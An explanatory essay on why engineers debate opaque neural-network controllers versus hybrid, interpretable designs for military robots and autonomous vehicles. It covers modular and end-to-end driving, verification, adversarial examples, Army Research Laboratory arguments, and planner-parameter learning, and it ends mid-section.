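# Black-box AI in military robots and autonomous vehicles: why some engineers prefer hybrid, interpretable designs

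## What makes a learned controller a black box

Mobile robots and self-driving vehicles run on software that turns sensor readings into commands for motors and steering. Engineers used to write nearly all of this software by hand. Increasingly, they instead train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. A learned controller is trained software that chooses a machine's actions. Most learned controllers are black boxes, which means people can record the inputs and outputs but can't tell from the steps in between why the machine acts as it does.

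Participants in the debate on military AI call this problem the "black box dilemma". Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from two common demands on AI, that it should do what people expect and that it should do so for reasons they can understand. A machine can meet either demand and fail the other. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for the study, describes "significant ambiguity" over what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system.

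Some engineers, many of them in defence research, respond to the dilemma with hybrid designs, which combine learned parts with hand-engineered planners, monitors or rules. Following a camera image through a robot to its wheels helps show what troubles them about the alternative. Two off-road cars, both one-fifth scale, allow a fair comparison. One uses a modular system, whose parts pass readable results to each other, and the other uses an end-to-end system, a single trained model that turns sensor data into driving commands.

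### From image to wheels in a modular system

*AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving truck that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army's research laboratory built for rough ground. It weighs 11 to 13 kilograms and drives at 6 to 10 metres per second. A neural network labels the terrain in its camera images 24 times a second. Other software combines the labels with depth measurements into an overhead map, while a laser scanner supplies the height of the ground and the position of obstacles. A separate module estimates where the truck is.

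The planner then generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle. It uses a model of how the truck moves to calculate where each sequence would take it over the next two seconds, in steps of a fiftieth of a second. It scores the resulting paths against the map, rejects paths that hit a tree, and chooses a command. The cycle repeats up to 50 times a second.

An engineer can inspect the output of each of these stages. Suppose the truck hits a tree. If the tree is missing from the map, the fault is in perception. If the map has the tree but the chosen path runs through it, the fault is in the planner. If the path was clear but the truck left it, the engineer would check the vehicle model first. Rana and colleagues check that model by replaying a recorded run and overlaying the predicted path on the one the truck took. They then adjust the parameters of a hand-written model or retrain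 a learned one. Some faults come from outside the software. Hot weather slowed the truck's processor enough to cause navigation failures, and direct sunlight washed out its camera images.

A stage in a modular system can still be hard to interpret. The modular design lets an engineer trace an error to one stage and see, for example, that the terrain labeller classified a pond as grass. But the labeller is a neural network, so the engineer may not be able to tell why it made that error.

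Modular designs also have drawbacks. *NeuPAN* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, describes them as reliable and easy to debug, but adds that small errors accumulate from one part to the next and can leave a robot stuck in cluttered places. One such error is that a box drawn around an obstacle never quite matches its shape. *NavOL* (2026) notes that modular designs also have trouble with rich sensory input such as images. Both papers describe a shift in research towards end-to-end learning for these reasons.

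### The same journey through one network

In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (2017), Pan, Cheng and colleagues put such a network on a 22-kilogram car and ran it around an oval dirt track about 30 metres long. The car shrinks each camera image to 160 by 80 pixels and feeds it, with the wheel speeds, into a network of about ten million weights. The network outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle, 50 times a second. The car has no map, no estimate of its own position and no list of candidate paths.

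The best version of the learned controller averaged about 6 metres per second, the same as the conventional controller it learned from. Its sensors cost under $500, compared with more than $6,000 for the conventional controller's positioning sensors.

The network is hard to inspect. Its layers pass each other features, which are arrays of numbers whose meaning nobody assigned in advance. If the car hits the edge of the track, the engineer has the image the network received, the command it produced and its ten million weights. There is no map to check for the missing edge, because the design doesn't require the network to represent an edge in any particular place, or at all.

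### How training sets the weights

Pan and colleagues trained their network by imitation. *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?* (2025) sets out the basic method for a wheeled indoor robot: collect pairs of sensor readings and expert commands, then adjust the weights to shrink the average squared difference between the expert's command and the network's. With aᵢ for the expert's command in example i, âᵢ for the network's, and N examples, training minimises

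L = (1/N) Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖²

A network can closely match its training examples and still drive badly, because a small mistake takes the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. In trials by Pan and colleagues, a network trained only on the teacher's own driving crashed at a boundary the teacher had rarely approached. With 9,000 examples, such a network completed on average 53% of the intended one-minute run. The researchers then let the half-trained network drive part of the time and recorded what the teacher would have done in the places it reached. Trained this way on the same number of examples, the network completed every run. This fits the theory, in which the worst-case gap between network and teacher grows with the square of the run's length when the network learns only from the teacher's driving, but in proportion to the length under the second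 method.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert commands. The machine tries actions, a formula scores the results, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, taught a small car to race this way from camera images in under 20 minutes of practice on each course, after preparing the image-processing part of the network on recordings from a different robot. Their score at each instant was

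r = (speed towards the next checkpoint) − (penalty if stuck) − (penalty for a collision, growing with its force)

The car learned to time its braking for corners and to avoid ground that slowed it down, though nobody had told it to do either. The reward formula specifies what counts as success and leaves the controller to find a method. This makes the technique attractive, but it also means that reading the formula does not reveal the method. Reinforcement learning also has practical problems. *NavOL* notes that rewards are often too rare to learn from and that engineers spend much effort reshaping them.

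A middle way is for the robot to learn a score from human demonstrations and for a planner to use that score to choose a route. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) uses this design to illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. In its example, a robot is trained where there is no water. Training assigns a weight to each type of terrain, but the weight for water stays at its starting value because no demonstration includes water, so the robot fails to avoid water when it is sent somewhere that has it.

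An engineer can find the fault in this simple system before the robot enters water, because a single weight represents water and that weight has not changed. Ellis and colleagues then made the robot treat terrain with an uncertain weight as dangerous, and in simulation it avoided the hazardous ground completely in two of three test scenarios. A network of ten million weights can have the same gap in its training, with no single weight that reveals it.

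### Why reading the weights does not reveal the reasons

An engineer can print all ten million weights of a learned controller and, given enough years, repeat by hand every multiplication that led to a steering command. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "very easy to look into" such a system, according to the testimony on openparliament.ca. He said the difficulty is that the systems are very complex and that humans designed how they learn but not everything they learn.

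A single weight in the car's network affects the response to many images. It has no label, and its effect depends on the values of the other weights. An engineer could therefore trace exactly how the network calculated a command and still not know, for example, whether the car was following the edge of the track. More expertise does not remove this obstacle. The philosopher Chirimuuta, writing on prediction and understanding, examines what a network's own builders can know about the processes between its input and its output.

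Engineers do have tools for looking inside a learned controller. Pan and colleagues averaged the activity in their network's layers and displayed it as an image. The deeper layers responded to the boundaries of the track and to parts of a building, but hardly at all to grass and dirt. Perhaps the car used the building as a landmark, in which case a lorry parked in front of it could greatly affect its driving. Or perhaps the activity had no influence on the steering. The image shows only where the network is active, so someone would have to cover the building and drive again to find out.

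Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that black-box software need not be beyond scrutiny. That seems right for much of what people want to know. The engineers can state what the racing car's training rewarded, what data it used and how often the car crashes, but it is harder for them to explain why the car turned the wheel at a particular moment.

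### Understanding, predicting, tracing and verifying

The field has no settled vocabulary. Chirimuuta cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's observation that everyone approves of interpretability but no one agrees on how to define it. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, groups explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability under transparency. Separating such properties is more useful for engineering, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

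Interpretability is how well a person can work out from the system itself why it acts as it does and what it would do in another case. A post hoc explanation is an account that someone produces after the fact for a system that is not itself readable. It may not match the real cause, as in the example of the picture of the building. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance, by any means, what the system will do in a stated range of situations.

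A very small network might set a robot's speed from two readings, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the slope of the ground, each rounded to one of 256 values. It has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can list the output for every one in moments. The list makes the network perfectly predictable, but the network is still opaque, because an engineer may have no idea why it slows down on one slope and not on a slightly steeper one. Making such a list is impossible for the car on the dirt track. Its camera image contains 38,400 colour values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 92,000 digits.

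In a rulebook of 10,000 interacting rules, by contrast, anyone can read each rule, such as an instruction to halve the speed on wet slopes. But 10,000 rules make nearly 50 million pairs, and any pair may conflict. Supporters of rule-based software often claim that one can add or delete a rule without modifying the rest. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) examines that claim and concedes that a new rule may contradict an old one.

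A program made of readable rules can still be hard to interpret as a whole. Digital Equipment Corporation ran into this problem in practice with XCON, a program that worked out configurations for its computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew over seven years to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It performed satisfactorily but became harder and harder to modify. Strictly, this is evidence about maintenance, but it also bears on prediction, because changing a rule safely requires foreseeing what the change will do. A computer can run the rules on any one case and report the result, but a human reader can't tell from them how the program will behave across all the cases it may meet.

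Traceability is the degree to which someone can reconstruct from records what a system took in, what it computed and what it did. A crash log from an end-to-end car might contain the last image, the command for full throttle that followed, and the jolt of the impact half a second later. That record could be complete and still not show the reason for the throttle command. Complete records are also hard to keep on a small robot. Rana and colleagues found that recording everything overloaded their truck's computer and made sensor drivers fail, so they record only what each experiment needs.

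A controller that uses explicit reasons to make decisions can record them in its log. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a rover for a nuclear waste store whose main decisions come from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. If the rover turned away from a waypoint, its log would contain the belief that an obstacle was in the way and the rule against collisions. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a certain spot, and the software would test the instruction internally and report which condition blocked it. A crash log could not answer that question, because the move never happened. The rover is a worked example that Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built.

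Verifiability is the degree to which someone can establish, by inspection, testing or proof, whether a system meets a stated requirement. The small speed-setting network is fully verifiable against a speed limit because a computer can check each of its 65,536 outputs, even if nobody understands the network. For larger networks, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof about a model of the system over a stated range of inputs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off in which systems built on explicit symbols and logic are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems usually scale better to complex tasks.

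### From verified to safe

A system can satisfy every listed requirement and still be dangerous because the list is incomplete. The small network, for example, may obey its speed limit everywhere and still go far too fast for ice. Test conditions also matter. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, where requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran up against the limitations of the physical hardware.

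Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Another project in the workshop report gives the example of a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the drone can lose its signal. The engineers listed the hazards, including collisions and, at worst, fire or explosion. From these they derived safety requirements, centred on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land by itself after a failure, and they gathered evidence from laboratory trials and a simulated mine. Because of distribution shift, a safety case applies only to its stated setting, so this work would not justify flying the same drone through a forest.

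### Hybrid does not mean interpretable

Adding hand-written parts to a system does not necessarily make it understandable, though advocates of hybrid designs sometimes speak as if it did. "Hybrid" describes how engineers put a system together, not how much a person can work out about it. The racing car of Stachowicz and colleagues, for example, is a hybrid. A simple hand-written program gives the car its next checkpoint and, when the car gets stuck, reverses it a short way at a random steering angle. Anyone can follow that program, but doing so does not help them understand why the network brakes where it does.

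AlphaTruck can be a hybrid in a second way. Its planner can use either a hand-written model of how the truck moves or a learned one with about 600,000 weights. An engineer can compare each path the learned model predicts with what happened, but cannot tell directly from the model why it predicts a skid. Rana and colleagues found that below about 4 metres per second the hand-written model tracks just as well and runs faster, so there is little reason to use the learned one at low speed. At higher speeds, where slip and drift dominate, the learned model starts to be worth using.

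Luckcuck and colleagues would confine neural networks to narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in images, and use logic to make the decisions. This makes the decisions readable, but they can still be wrong if the information behind them is wrong. If the vision network mistakes a shadow for a drum of waste, the rover will avoid a drum that isn't there, even though its reasoning is clear and logical.

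An older survey, *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (2020), counted how many learned navigation systems offered explainability or safety assurance. Of 74 papers, 43 described end-to-end systems, and none of those attempted explainability. The other 31 described systems that were partly explainable because they kept some conventional components. Only 12 of the 74 offered some form of safety assurance, always through a conventional component. The survey calls hybrids the best practice of their day on these grounds, but its figures show that at least 19 of the 31 systems with conventional components offered no safety assurance.

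## The case against opaque controllers on the battlefield

Much of the case for combining neural networks with other methods in military robots comes from scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL). In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019), Alexander Kott, then the laboratory's chief scientist, and Ethan Stump, one of its roboticists, expect soldiers and networked machines to fight in teams, and explain why the machine learning of the time was not ready for that. Evan Ackerman's IEEE Spectrum report on army robots, *How the U.S. Army Is Turning Robots Into Team Players*, has the subtitle "Engineers battle the limits of deep learning for battlefield bots". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.

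Kott and Stump do not present their reasons as a single formal argument, and some of the steps come from other engineers and officials. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Battlefields differ from the conditions in which engineers train controllers.
2. Battlefield data are scarce, and their labels are often poor.
3. An enemy will try to deceive the machine.
4. Nobody can reliably foresee an opaque controller's failures or trace them to a part.
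5. A machine that works beside soldiers needs assurance before they use it.
6. Therefore an opaque network should not have sole control of such a machine.

This conclusion allows neural networks almost anywhere in a robot, as long as something else can check or overrule them. It also depends on the unstated assumption that engineers can foresee, trace and check the failures of a hybrid better than those of a single network.

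### Unfamiliar ground

A self-driving taxi company can film and map a city before its cars carry passengers there, but Kott and Stump describe a battlefield as rubble-filled, unstable and quick to change. A robot there will meet enemy and civilian machines, and nobody can program or train it in advance for how all of them behave. Damage may also change how the robot moves. These are all cases of distribution shift, in which conditions differ from those in training.

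In 2018 Kott told the defence news site C4ISRNET that there were "no reliable solutions" to the problem of retraining machines for changing environments. He thought ground robots had the hardest job, especially in broken urban terrain, and did not expect success there soon.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called RACER to develop vehicles that cross rough country without a driver. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*, the agency says RACER adapts to new terrain in about a day, whereas earlier systems needed weeks of retraining. A day is fast enough for a unit that moves to another country, but too slow for a vehicle that meets floodwater for the first time in the middle of a mission. Adaptation also complicates assurance, because the adapted software is no longer quite what the testers approved.

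Another response is to train a model on such broad data that few things are new to it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defence work, add military objects to "open-world" models, which can recognise more than a fixed list of things. Their training method adjusts relatively few of the weights. They build on Concept Agent, a system that ARL helped to fund, in which a large language model plans a robot's task, evaluates progress and replans. Defence firms such as Scout AI now also build on general learned models.

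The reasoning behind this approach is plausible. A network trained only on dirt tracks has learned little that applies to a flooded street, while the training data of a model built on a vast range of images probably includes many flooded streets. Kott's 2018 remarks therefore apply less well to general models than to the narrow networks he had in mind. But broad training prepares a model better for ordinary variation than for something new that an enemy devises. It also makes gaps harder to find than in the robot of Ellis and colleagues, where one untouched weight revealed the gap. Comparing how often a general model and a hybrid fail in places new to both would settle the matter.

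### Few examples and poor labels

Kott told C4ISRNET that the recent successes of machine learning depended on enormous amounts of clean data. An algorithm given a million pictures of cats and a million of dogs can learn to tell them apart, he said, but "that is not going to happen on the battlefield". Kott and Stump compare battlefield data with ImageNet, the labelled image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. Its images mostly show one main object each, sorted into 1,000 classes. Images from the field show half-hidden objects that could be several things, and few have useful labels. Both sides also keep changing their tactics, which makes old examples less useful. Gervits, an army researcher, says in the U.S. Army's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* that data for army tasks are often difficult and expensive to collect.

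Simulation can supply many training examples. *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, in Breaking Defense, describes an army researcher who led a team that had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights. But it calls the simulated world of a related programme "radically simplified", and a controller trained in such a world faces a large distribution shift outside it. Kott and Stump want simulations with realistic enemies and civilians, and consider the ones in video games too limited.

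ARL's roboticists have also tried giving the learned part less to learn. In AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots*, the laboratory's Maggie Wigness describes a robot that learned from a handful of human drives to keep near the edge of a road, or to move covertly behind obstacles. AFCEA is an association for military communications and electronics. The robot's method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starts from the assumption that a human driver is more likely to choose a route with a higher score:

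P(route) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ)

Each f measures a feature of the route, such as how much of it crosses grass, and each w is the value the human driver seems to place on that feature. Training adjusts the w's until the routes the model favours have, on average, the same features as the routes the driver took. An engineer can read the w's, and when there are not many, a few demonstrations can be enough to set them.

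Soldiers could correct such a robot in the field. ARL's John Rogers says in AFCEA's *Improving Battle Buddy Bots* that a soldier who dislikes what the robot is doing can take over, steer it to where it should be, and let it learn from the correction. Researchers tried a version of this by deliberately giving a robot bad instructions and then intervening, and the robot changed its behaviour immediately.

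The robot still depends on a neural network to estimate how much grass a route crosses. This deep-learning system, from Carnegie Mellon University, labels every pixel of the camera image by terrain type. The hybrid design therefore eases the shortage of data for choosing routes but not for recognising terrain. The shortage is not, by itself, an objection to opacity, because a readable statistical model would also do badly if its few examples were wrong.

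### An enemy who sets out to deceive

Kott and Stump treat the enemy as the most important difference between military and civilian robots. An enemy will jam radio links, plant malicious software and show the machines misleading things. Neural networks have a particular weakness here, which researchers call adversarial examples. Given an image x and a network f, an attacker looks for a change δ such that

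‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The limit ε keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice, but the network still gives a different answer. Kott and Stump write that researchers first treated such tricks as an amusement, but later work showed that they succeed in physical surroundings, require no inside knowledge of the network, and are very hard to detect in isolation. Opacity makes this worse because engineers who don't know which image features a network relies on can't easily tell which changes would fool it.

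As a remedy, Kott and Stump propose making learning one part of a larger system, in which other models and other kinds of data check its results. If an enemy paints a panel to look like open road, the painting may fool the camera, but a laser scanner still detects a solid surface a few metres ahead. To fool both sensors, the enemy has to produce two deceptions that agree.

That is a good argument for independent checks but a weak one for interpretability. Two unreadable networks, one using the camera and one the laser, could protect the robot from the panel. A planner with fully readable rules would still drive into it if the camera were its only source. Readable rules can even help an attacker. An enemy who captures one robot and finds a rule to stop for anyone in its path knows how to stop all the others.

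The army has continued to pay for work on these weaknesses. The ARO MURI project's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* describes completed university research on networks that cope badly with sensor noise, altered images and distribution shift, and on ways to monitor them in operation. The researchers had a robot, standing in for a battlefield machine, carry out scavenger hunts while an adversary interfered.

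### Failures that nobody foresees

Besides the likelihood of failure, the argument depends on the claim that people can't anticipate an opaque controller's failures or find their source. Kott and Stump expect soldiers to face machines whose actions "may appear inexplicable". Igor Cherepinsky, then director of autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, said in Breaking Defense's 2017 article *Artificial Stupidity*, "Machine learning cannot be verified and certified."

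Sikorsky wanted its automated helicopter to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so flight tests alone could never confirm the figure, and engineers have to reason from the design. Cherepinsky's team tried some deep learning in its flying laboratory, but for the product it chose "deterministic" software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

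Determinism is the wrong dividing line, however, because a trained network with fixed weights will normally give the same steering command each time it receives an identical image. But a slightly different image may produce a very different command, and nobody can say in advance which images will do so. Cherepinsky's verdict is also wrong for very small networks, though much fairer for the large ones that read camera images. Kott and Stump are more hopeful even about the large ones, since they expect end-to-end learning eventually to recover the ability to "formally prove correctness", which would greatly weaken their own argument.

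Hand-written systems also fail unexpectedly. During the 2003 Iraq war, conventionally engineered US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. *Artificial Stupidity* cites Patriot's attacks on friendly planes as an example of people trusting machines too much.

*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) recounts how the Soviet system for detecting nuclear launches malfunctioned in September 1983 and reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the warning. His reasons were that it made no sense for the United States to launch only five missiles, the system was new, the message had passed its verification checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar showed nothing. He could judge the warning without understanding the fault inside the system because he had other evidence to compare it with, much as the laser scanner in the earlier example would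 expose a painted road.

Readable structure does not guarantee good performance either. In *Human-Scale Mobile Manipulation Using RoMan*, Kessens, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) tested a tracked, two-armed robot that ARL built with several partners. Neural networks recognise objects, conventional planners move the arms, and a behaviour tree, a branching plan that a person can read, puts the steps in order. One branch has the robot try to lift an object and, if that fails, drag it. Engineers can mark a step "once" so that the robot does not repeat an attempt that might damage it.

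RoMan opened a closed container and took something out without help in 56% of attempts. When it cleared heavy debris from a road, 64% of runs needed no more than one human intervention. Long tasks often fail even when each step is reliable. If ten steps each work 95% of the time, all ten will work in only about 60% of attempts. The behaviour tree lets an engineer see whether RoMan failed to grasp the debris or failed to drag it, which helps with repairs. But these results don't show that its designers could foresee most failures, so the case for hybrids is stronger on tracing failures than on foreseeing them.

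### Human soldiers are opaque too

Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, argues that people are poor at explaining their own decisions, and so questions the standard that critics apply to machines. These critics assume that a commander can find out why a soldier fired but could not find out why an opaque weapon did.

In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, yet none of them mentioned the words as a reason, and some said they liked the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter secretly gave them the photograph they had not chosen. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily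 explained a choice they had not made. These post hoc explanations have the same weakness as those engineers produce for neural networks.

Kovite discusses two US attacks in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers who had come under fire every day for a week called in an air strike on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men building a fighting position. In 2015, US forces hit a hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a member of the air crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians, and someone on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. Kovite thinks a well-designed algorithm would be less prone to such mistakes, and that an AI able to explain its decisions could be easier to correct than a person.

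The psychology shows that critics sometimes demand from machines an insight that no soldier can give, but this is little support for opaque controllers. Kovite hopes for AI that can explain its decisions, which is what the critics want too. The claim that an algorithm would have done better in Afghanistan is a conjecture, since nobody ran one on those cases.

Armies have long experience of the mistakes frightened or exhausted people make, and they use training, ranks and second opinions to guard against them. They have no comparable experience with learned controllers. Soldiers also differ from each other, while a thousand robots running the same network share the same flaw, and an enemy who discovers it can use it against all of them.

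### Assurance, trust and the cost of explanations

Few people dispute that a machine needs assurance before it works beside soldiers. Stuart Young, who managed ARL's research on AI for manoeuvre, told AFCEA that "you can't deploy systems that are too brittle", meaning systems that fail when some small thing changes. Robert Work, the outgoing deputy secretary of defense, said in 2017 that commanders would have to understand how an AI works before they trusted it, and called for tests to show that machines "will do exactly what you expect them to". A learned controller could pass such tests of predictability even if no one understood how it made its decisions.

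Jason Matheny gave the best-known figure on what explanations cost. Breaking Defense reports a talk he gave in 2017 as director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One of its programmes, on software to help analysts make sense of large amounts of data, admitted only systems that could explain their conclusions in ordinary language. Meeting this rule took up about half the researchers' effort and annoyed them. In most cases they could not use the best deep networks, and turned to kernel methods, which score a new case by its similarity to stored examples:

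score(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a stored example, k measures how similar it is to the new case, and αᵢ is its learned influence. An analyst can check which examples contributed most to the score. Matheny said the programme accepted "a 20-30 percent performance loss" compared with the most advanced software, but analysts adopted the tools because they could explain the results to their superiors.

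This trade-off can be worthwhile. A readable tool that gives three-quarters of the benefit per use does more good in total if analysts would use the better tool less than three-quarters as often. But Matheny did not say what the percentage measured, and described no trial in which analysts could choose between explained and unexplained tools. The figure also comes from work in which people read each result and defend it to a superior, whereas nobody reads a robot's steering commands as they arrive 50 times a second. The example is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a machine that drives itself, though it is good evidence that explanations can help people accept a tool's advice.

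Soldiers may trust a robot for reasons that have little to do with its inner workings. Kott told C4ISRNET that a supply robot reassures the people waiting for it by reporting its direction and what it is doing, even if they doubt the route. In an article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Stump imagines each squad training with its own robot, so that soldiers learn how it reacts while it learns their tactics. A robot with an opaque controller could do both. Such trust is useful, but the Patriot cases show that people can trust a machine that does not deserve it.

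### What caution costs

An army that waits for better assurance may lose to one that does not. *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* describes war games in which DARPA and the US Army gave real soldiers command of simulated swarms reinforcing a unit of 200 to 300 people. The soldiers kept interrupting the machines. An expert on the programme warned that transmitting an image and waiting for a person to press a button is "an eternity at machine speed". Sending images also requires a good enough radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. A private-sector scientist complained of "an over-emphasis on explainability".

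Human approval causes the delay, and a hybrid design doesn't necessarily need it. AlphaTruck's planner, for example, rejects dangerous paths without human approval. Requiring a machine to reason in ways that people can follow has a different drawback, which may be more serious. In the army's simulations, reinforcement learning found tactics that surprised the researchers, and a rule that every move must make sense to a person would have excluded some of them. Most such tactics fail, according to the article. A monitor that checks only for collisions or forbidden areas would let the machine try any tactic that avoids both.

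*Artificial Stupidity* points out that people turn off software they find too opaque or unpredictable, and suggests that this could amount to "unilateral disarmament" if Russia and China keep theirs running. On that view, explanations help get AI into use sooner. Whether they speed up adoption or slow it down probably depends on who has to accept the machine and how much the explanations reduce its performance.

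### How ARL combines learning with other methods

ARL's own robots use learning in ways the conclusion permits. Besides the terrain labeller, Stump describes a controller that steers a robot politely through a crowd, which researchers trained on camera recordings of people in a busy shopping mall. The National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) says the laboratory's teams develop autonomy algorithms "compositionally", that is, by combining parts. Other hybrids use learning to adjust the settings of a conventional planner, as in adaptive planner parameter learning, or combine networks with logical rules, as in DARPA's CLARA programme.

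The argument depends on an unstated assumption that such combinations are safer than a single network. Neither Kott and Stump nor the RoMan trials test this, and the trials did not compare RoMan with an end-to-end system on the same tasks. The argument still gives a good reason not to rely on one opaque network where lives are at stake, because the network's failures are hard to catch in advance and a second source of evidence may catch some of them in time. It does not establish that the second source has to be interpretable, or that any particular hybrid is good enough to deploy.

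### Army ground robots in late 2026

On 15 October 2026, four vehicles from the RACER programme hunted for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the others waited. It detected a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to send an explosive drone. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

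The US European Command had asked for the experiment, one of many that autumn, to see whether such vehicles could go ahead of troops and find the enemy. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration that combined uncrewed ground vehicles with drones and existing missiles. The army also plans to test supply robots in Minnesota for use in the Arctic, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). Snow and extreme cold will further test how well these machines cope with distribution shift.

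Manufacturers are preparing for larger orders. *AUSA 2026* (Cazalet, 2026) describes a proposal for a cheap robot based on the Humvee, and *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Forterra has put its AutoDrive software on a new vehicle. ARL has moved towards general models. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* describes robots that use generative AI to assess battle damage and can respond to ordinary language.

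Overland AI, whose ground autonomy software ARL researchers have helped to test, designs for places where the radio link fails. Its chief executive, Byron Boots, says in Defence Blog's *U.S. Marine Corps just tested a self-driving artillery platform* that such conditions are "not an edge case" for the Marines. Under the Fort Knox rule, a vehicle that lost its link would have to hold its fire because it could not receive permission to shoot. It would still have to keep driving, and with no operator watching, any check on its learned controller would have to run on board.

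## Letting learning tune a conventional planner

An engineer can build a check into a robot by having a hand-engineered planner choose every motion and letting learning adjust only the planner's settings. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory (ARL) and the University of Texas at Austin have built such hybrids since 2020, calling the approach adaptive planner parameter learning (APPL). In ARL's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), ARL's Garrett Warnell says that such a robot keeps the "optimality, explainability and safety" of classical navigation while adapting to new places. The experiments give good evidence that it adapts, but the evidence on safety is mixed because the planner's protection depends on the settings that learning changes.

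### What the planner's settings do

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *APPLD*, write the planner as a function:

a = G(x; θ)

Here x is the situation, which includes the sensor readings, the robot's position and its goal, and θ is the list of settings, or parameters. The resulting command, a, is a forward speed and a turning speed. Engineers write G by hand, and learning never changes it.

Most APPL experiments use a planner from 1997 called the dynamic window approach (DWA). Like AlphaTruck's planner, it generates many candidate commands, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the one with the best score. Roughly, it minimises

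cost = o × (closeness to obstacles) + p × (distance from the planned path) + g × (distance from the goal)

The weights o, p and g are three of the eight parameters that APPL adjusts. A larger g makes the robot press on towards its goal, and a larger o makes it give obstacles more room. Two other parameters cap the forward and turning speeds, and two more set how many values of each the planner tries. The last, the inflation radius, is a safety margin that the software adds around every obstacle on its map.

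The Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, can reach 2 metres per second, but its default settings are a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, a margin of 30 centimetres and 6 × 20 = 120 candidate commands. Like any fixed settings, these are a compromise. They make the robot slow in open space and may leave it with no command that fits in a tight gap.

### Learning the settings from one human drive

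The first APPL method starts with a recording of a person driving the robot. One of the researchers, who did not know the inner workings of DWA, drove a Jackal through a purpose-built maze with an Xbox controller. The drive took 52 seconds, and the robot logged its laser readings and the driver's commands.

An algorithm then split the recording wherever the pattern of laser readings or the driver's behaviour changed. The four resulting segments matched the four areas of the maze: curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and open space.

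Next, a computer searched for the settings that would have made the planner drive most like the human. For each segment k, it replayed the recorded situations through the planner with one candidate list after another, and kept the list with the smallest error:

θₖ = argmin_θ Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖²

The sum runs over the moments in the segment, and a is now the driver's command. Imitation learning minimises the same kind of error in an end-to-end car, but this search adjusts eight numbers instead of ten million. The search took about eight hours on a laptop and does not require knowing what any of the numbers means.

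A reader can still make sense of most of the results. For the corridor, the search set a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and 472 candidate commands, so the robot drives slowly while it looks for a path that fits. For open space, the limit rose to 1.59 metres per second.

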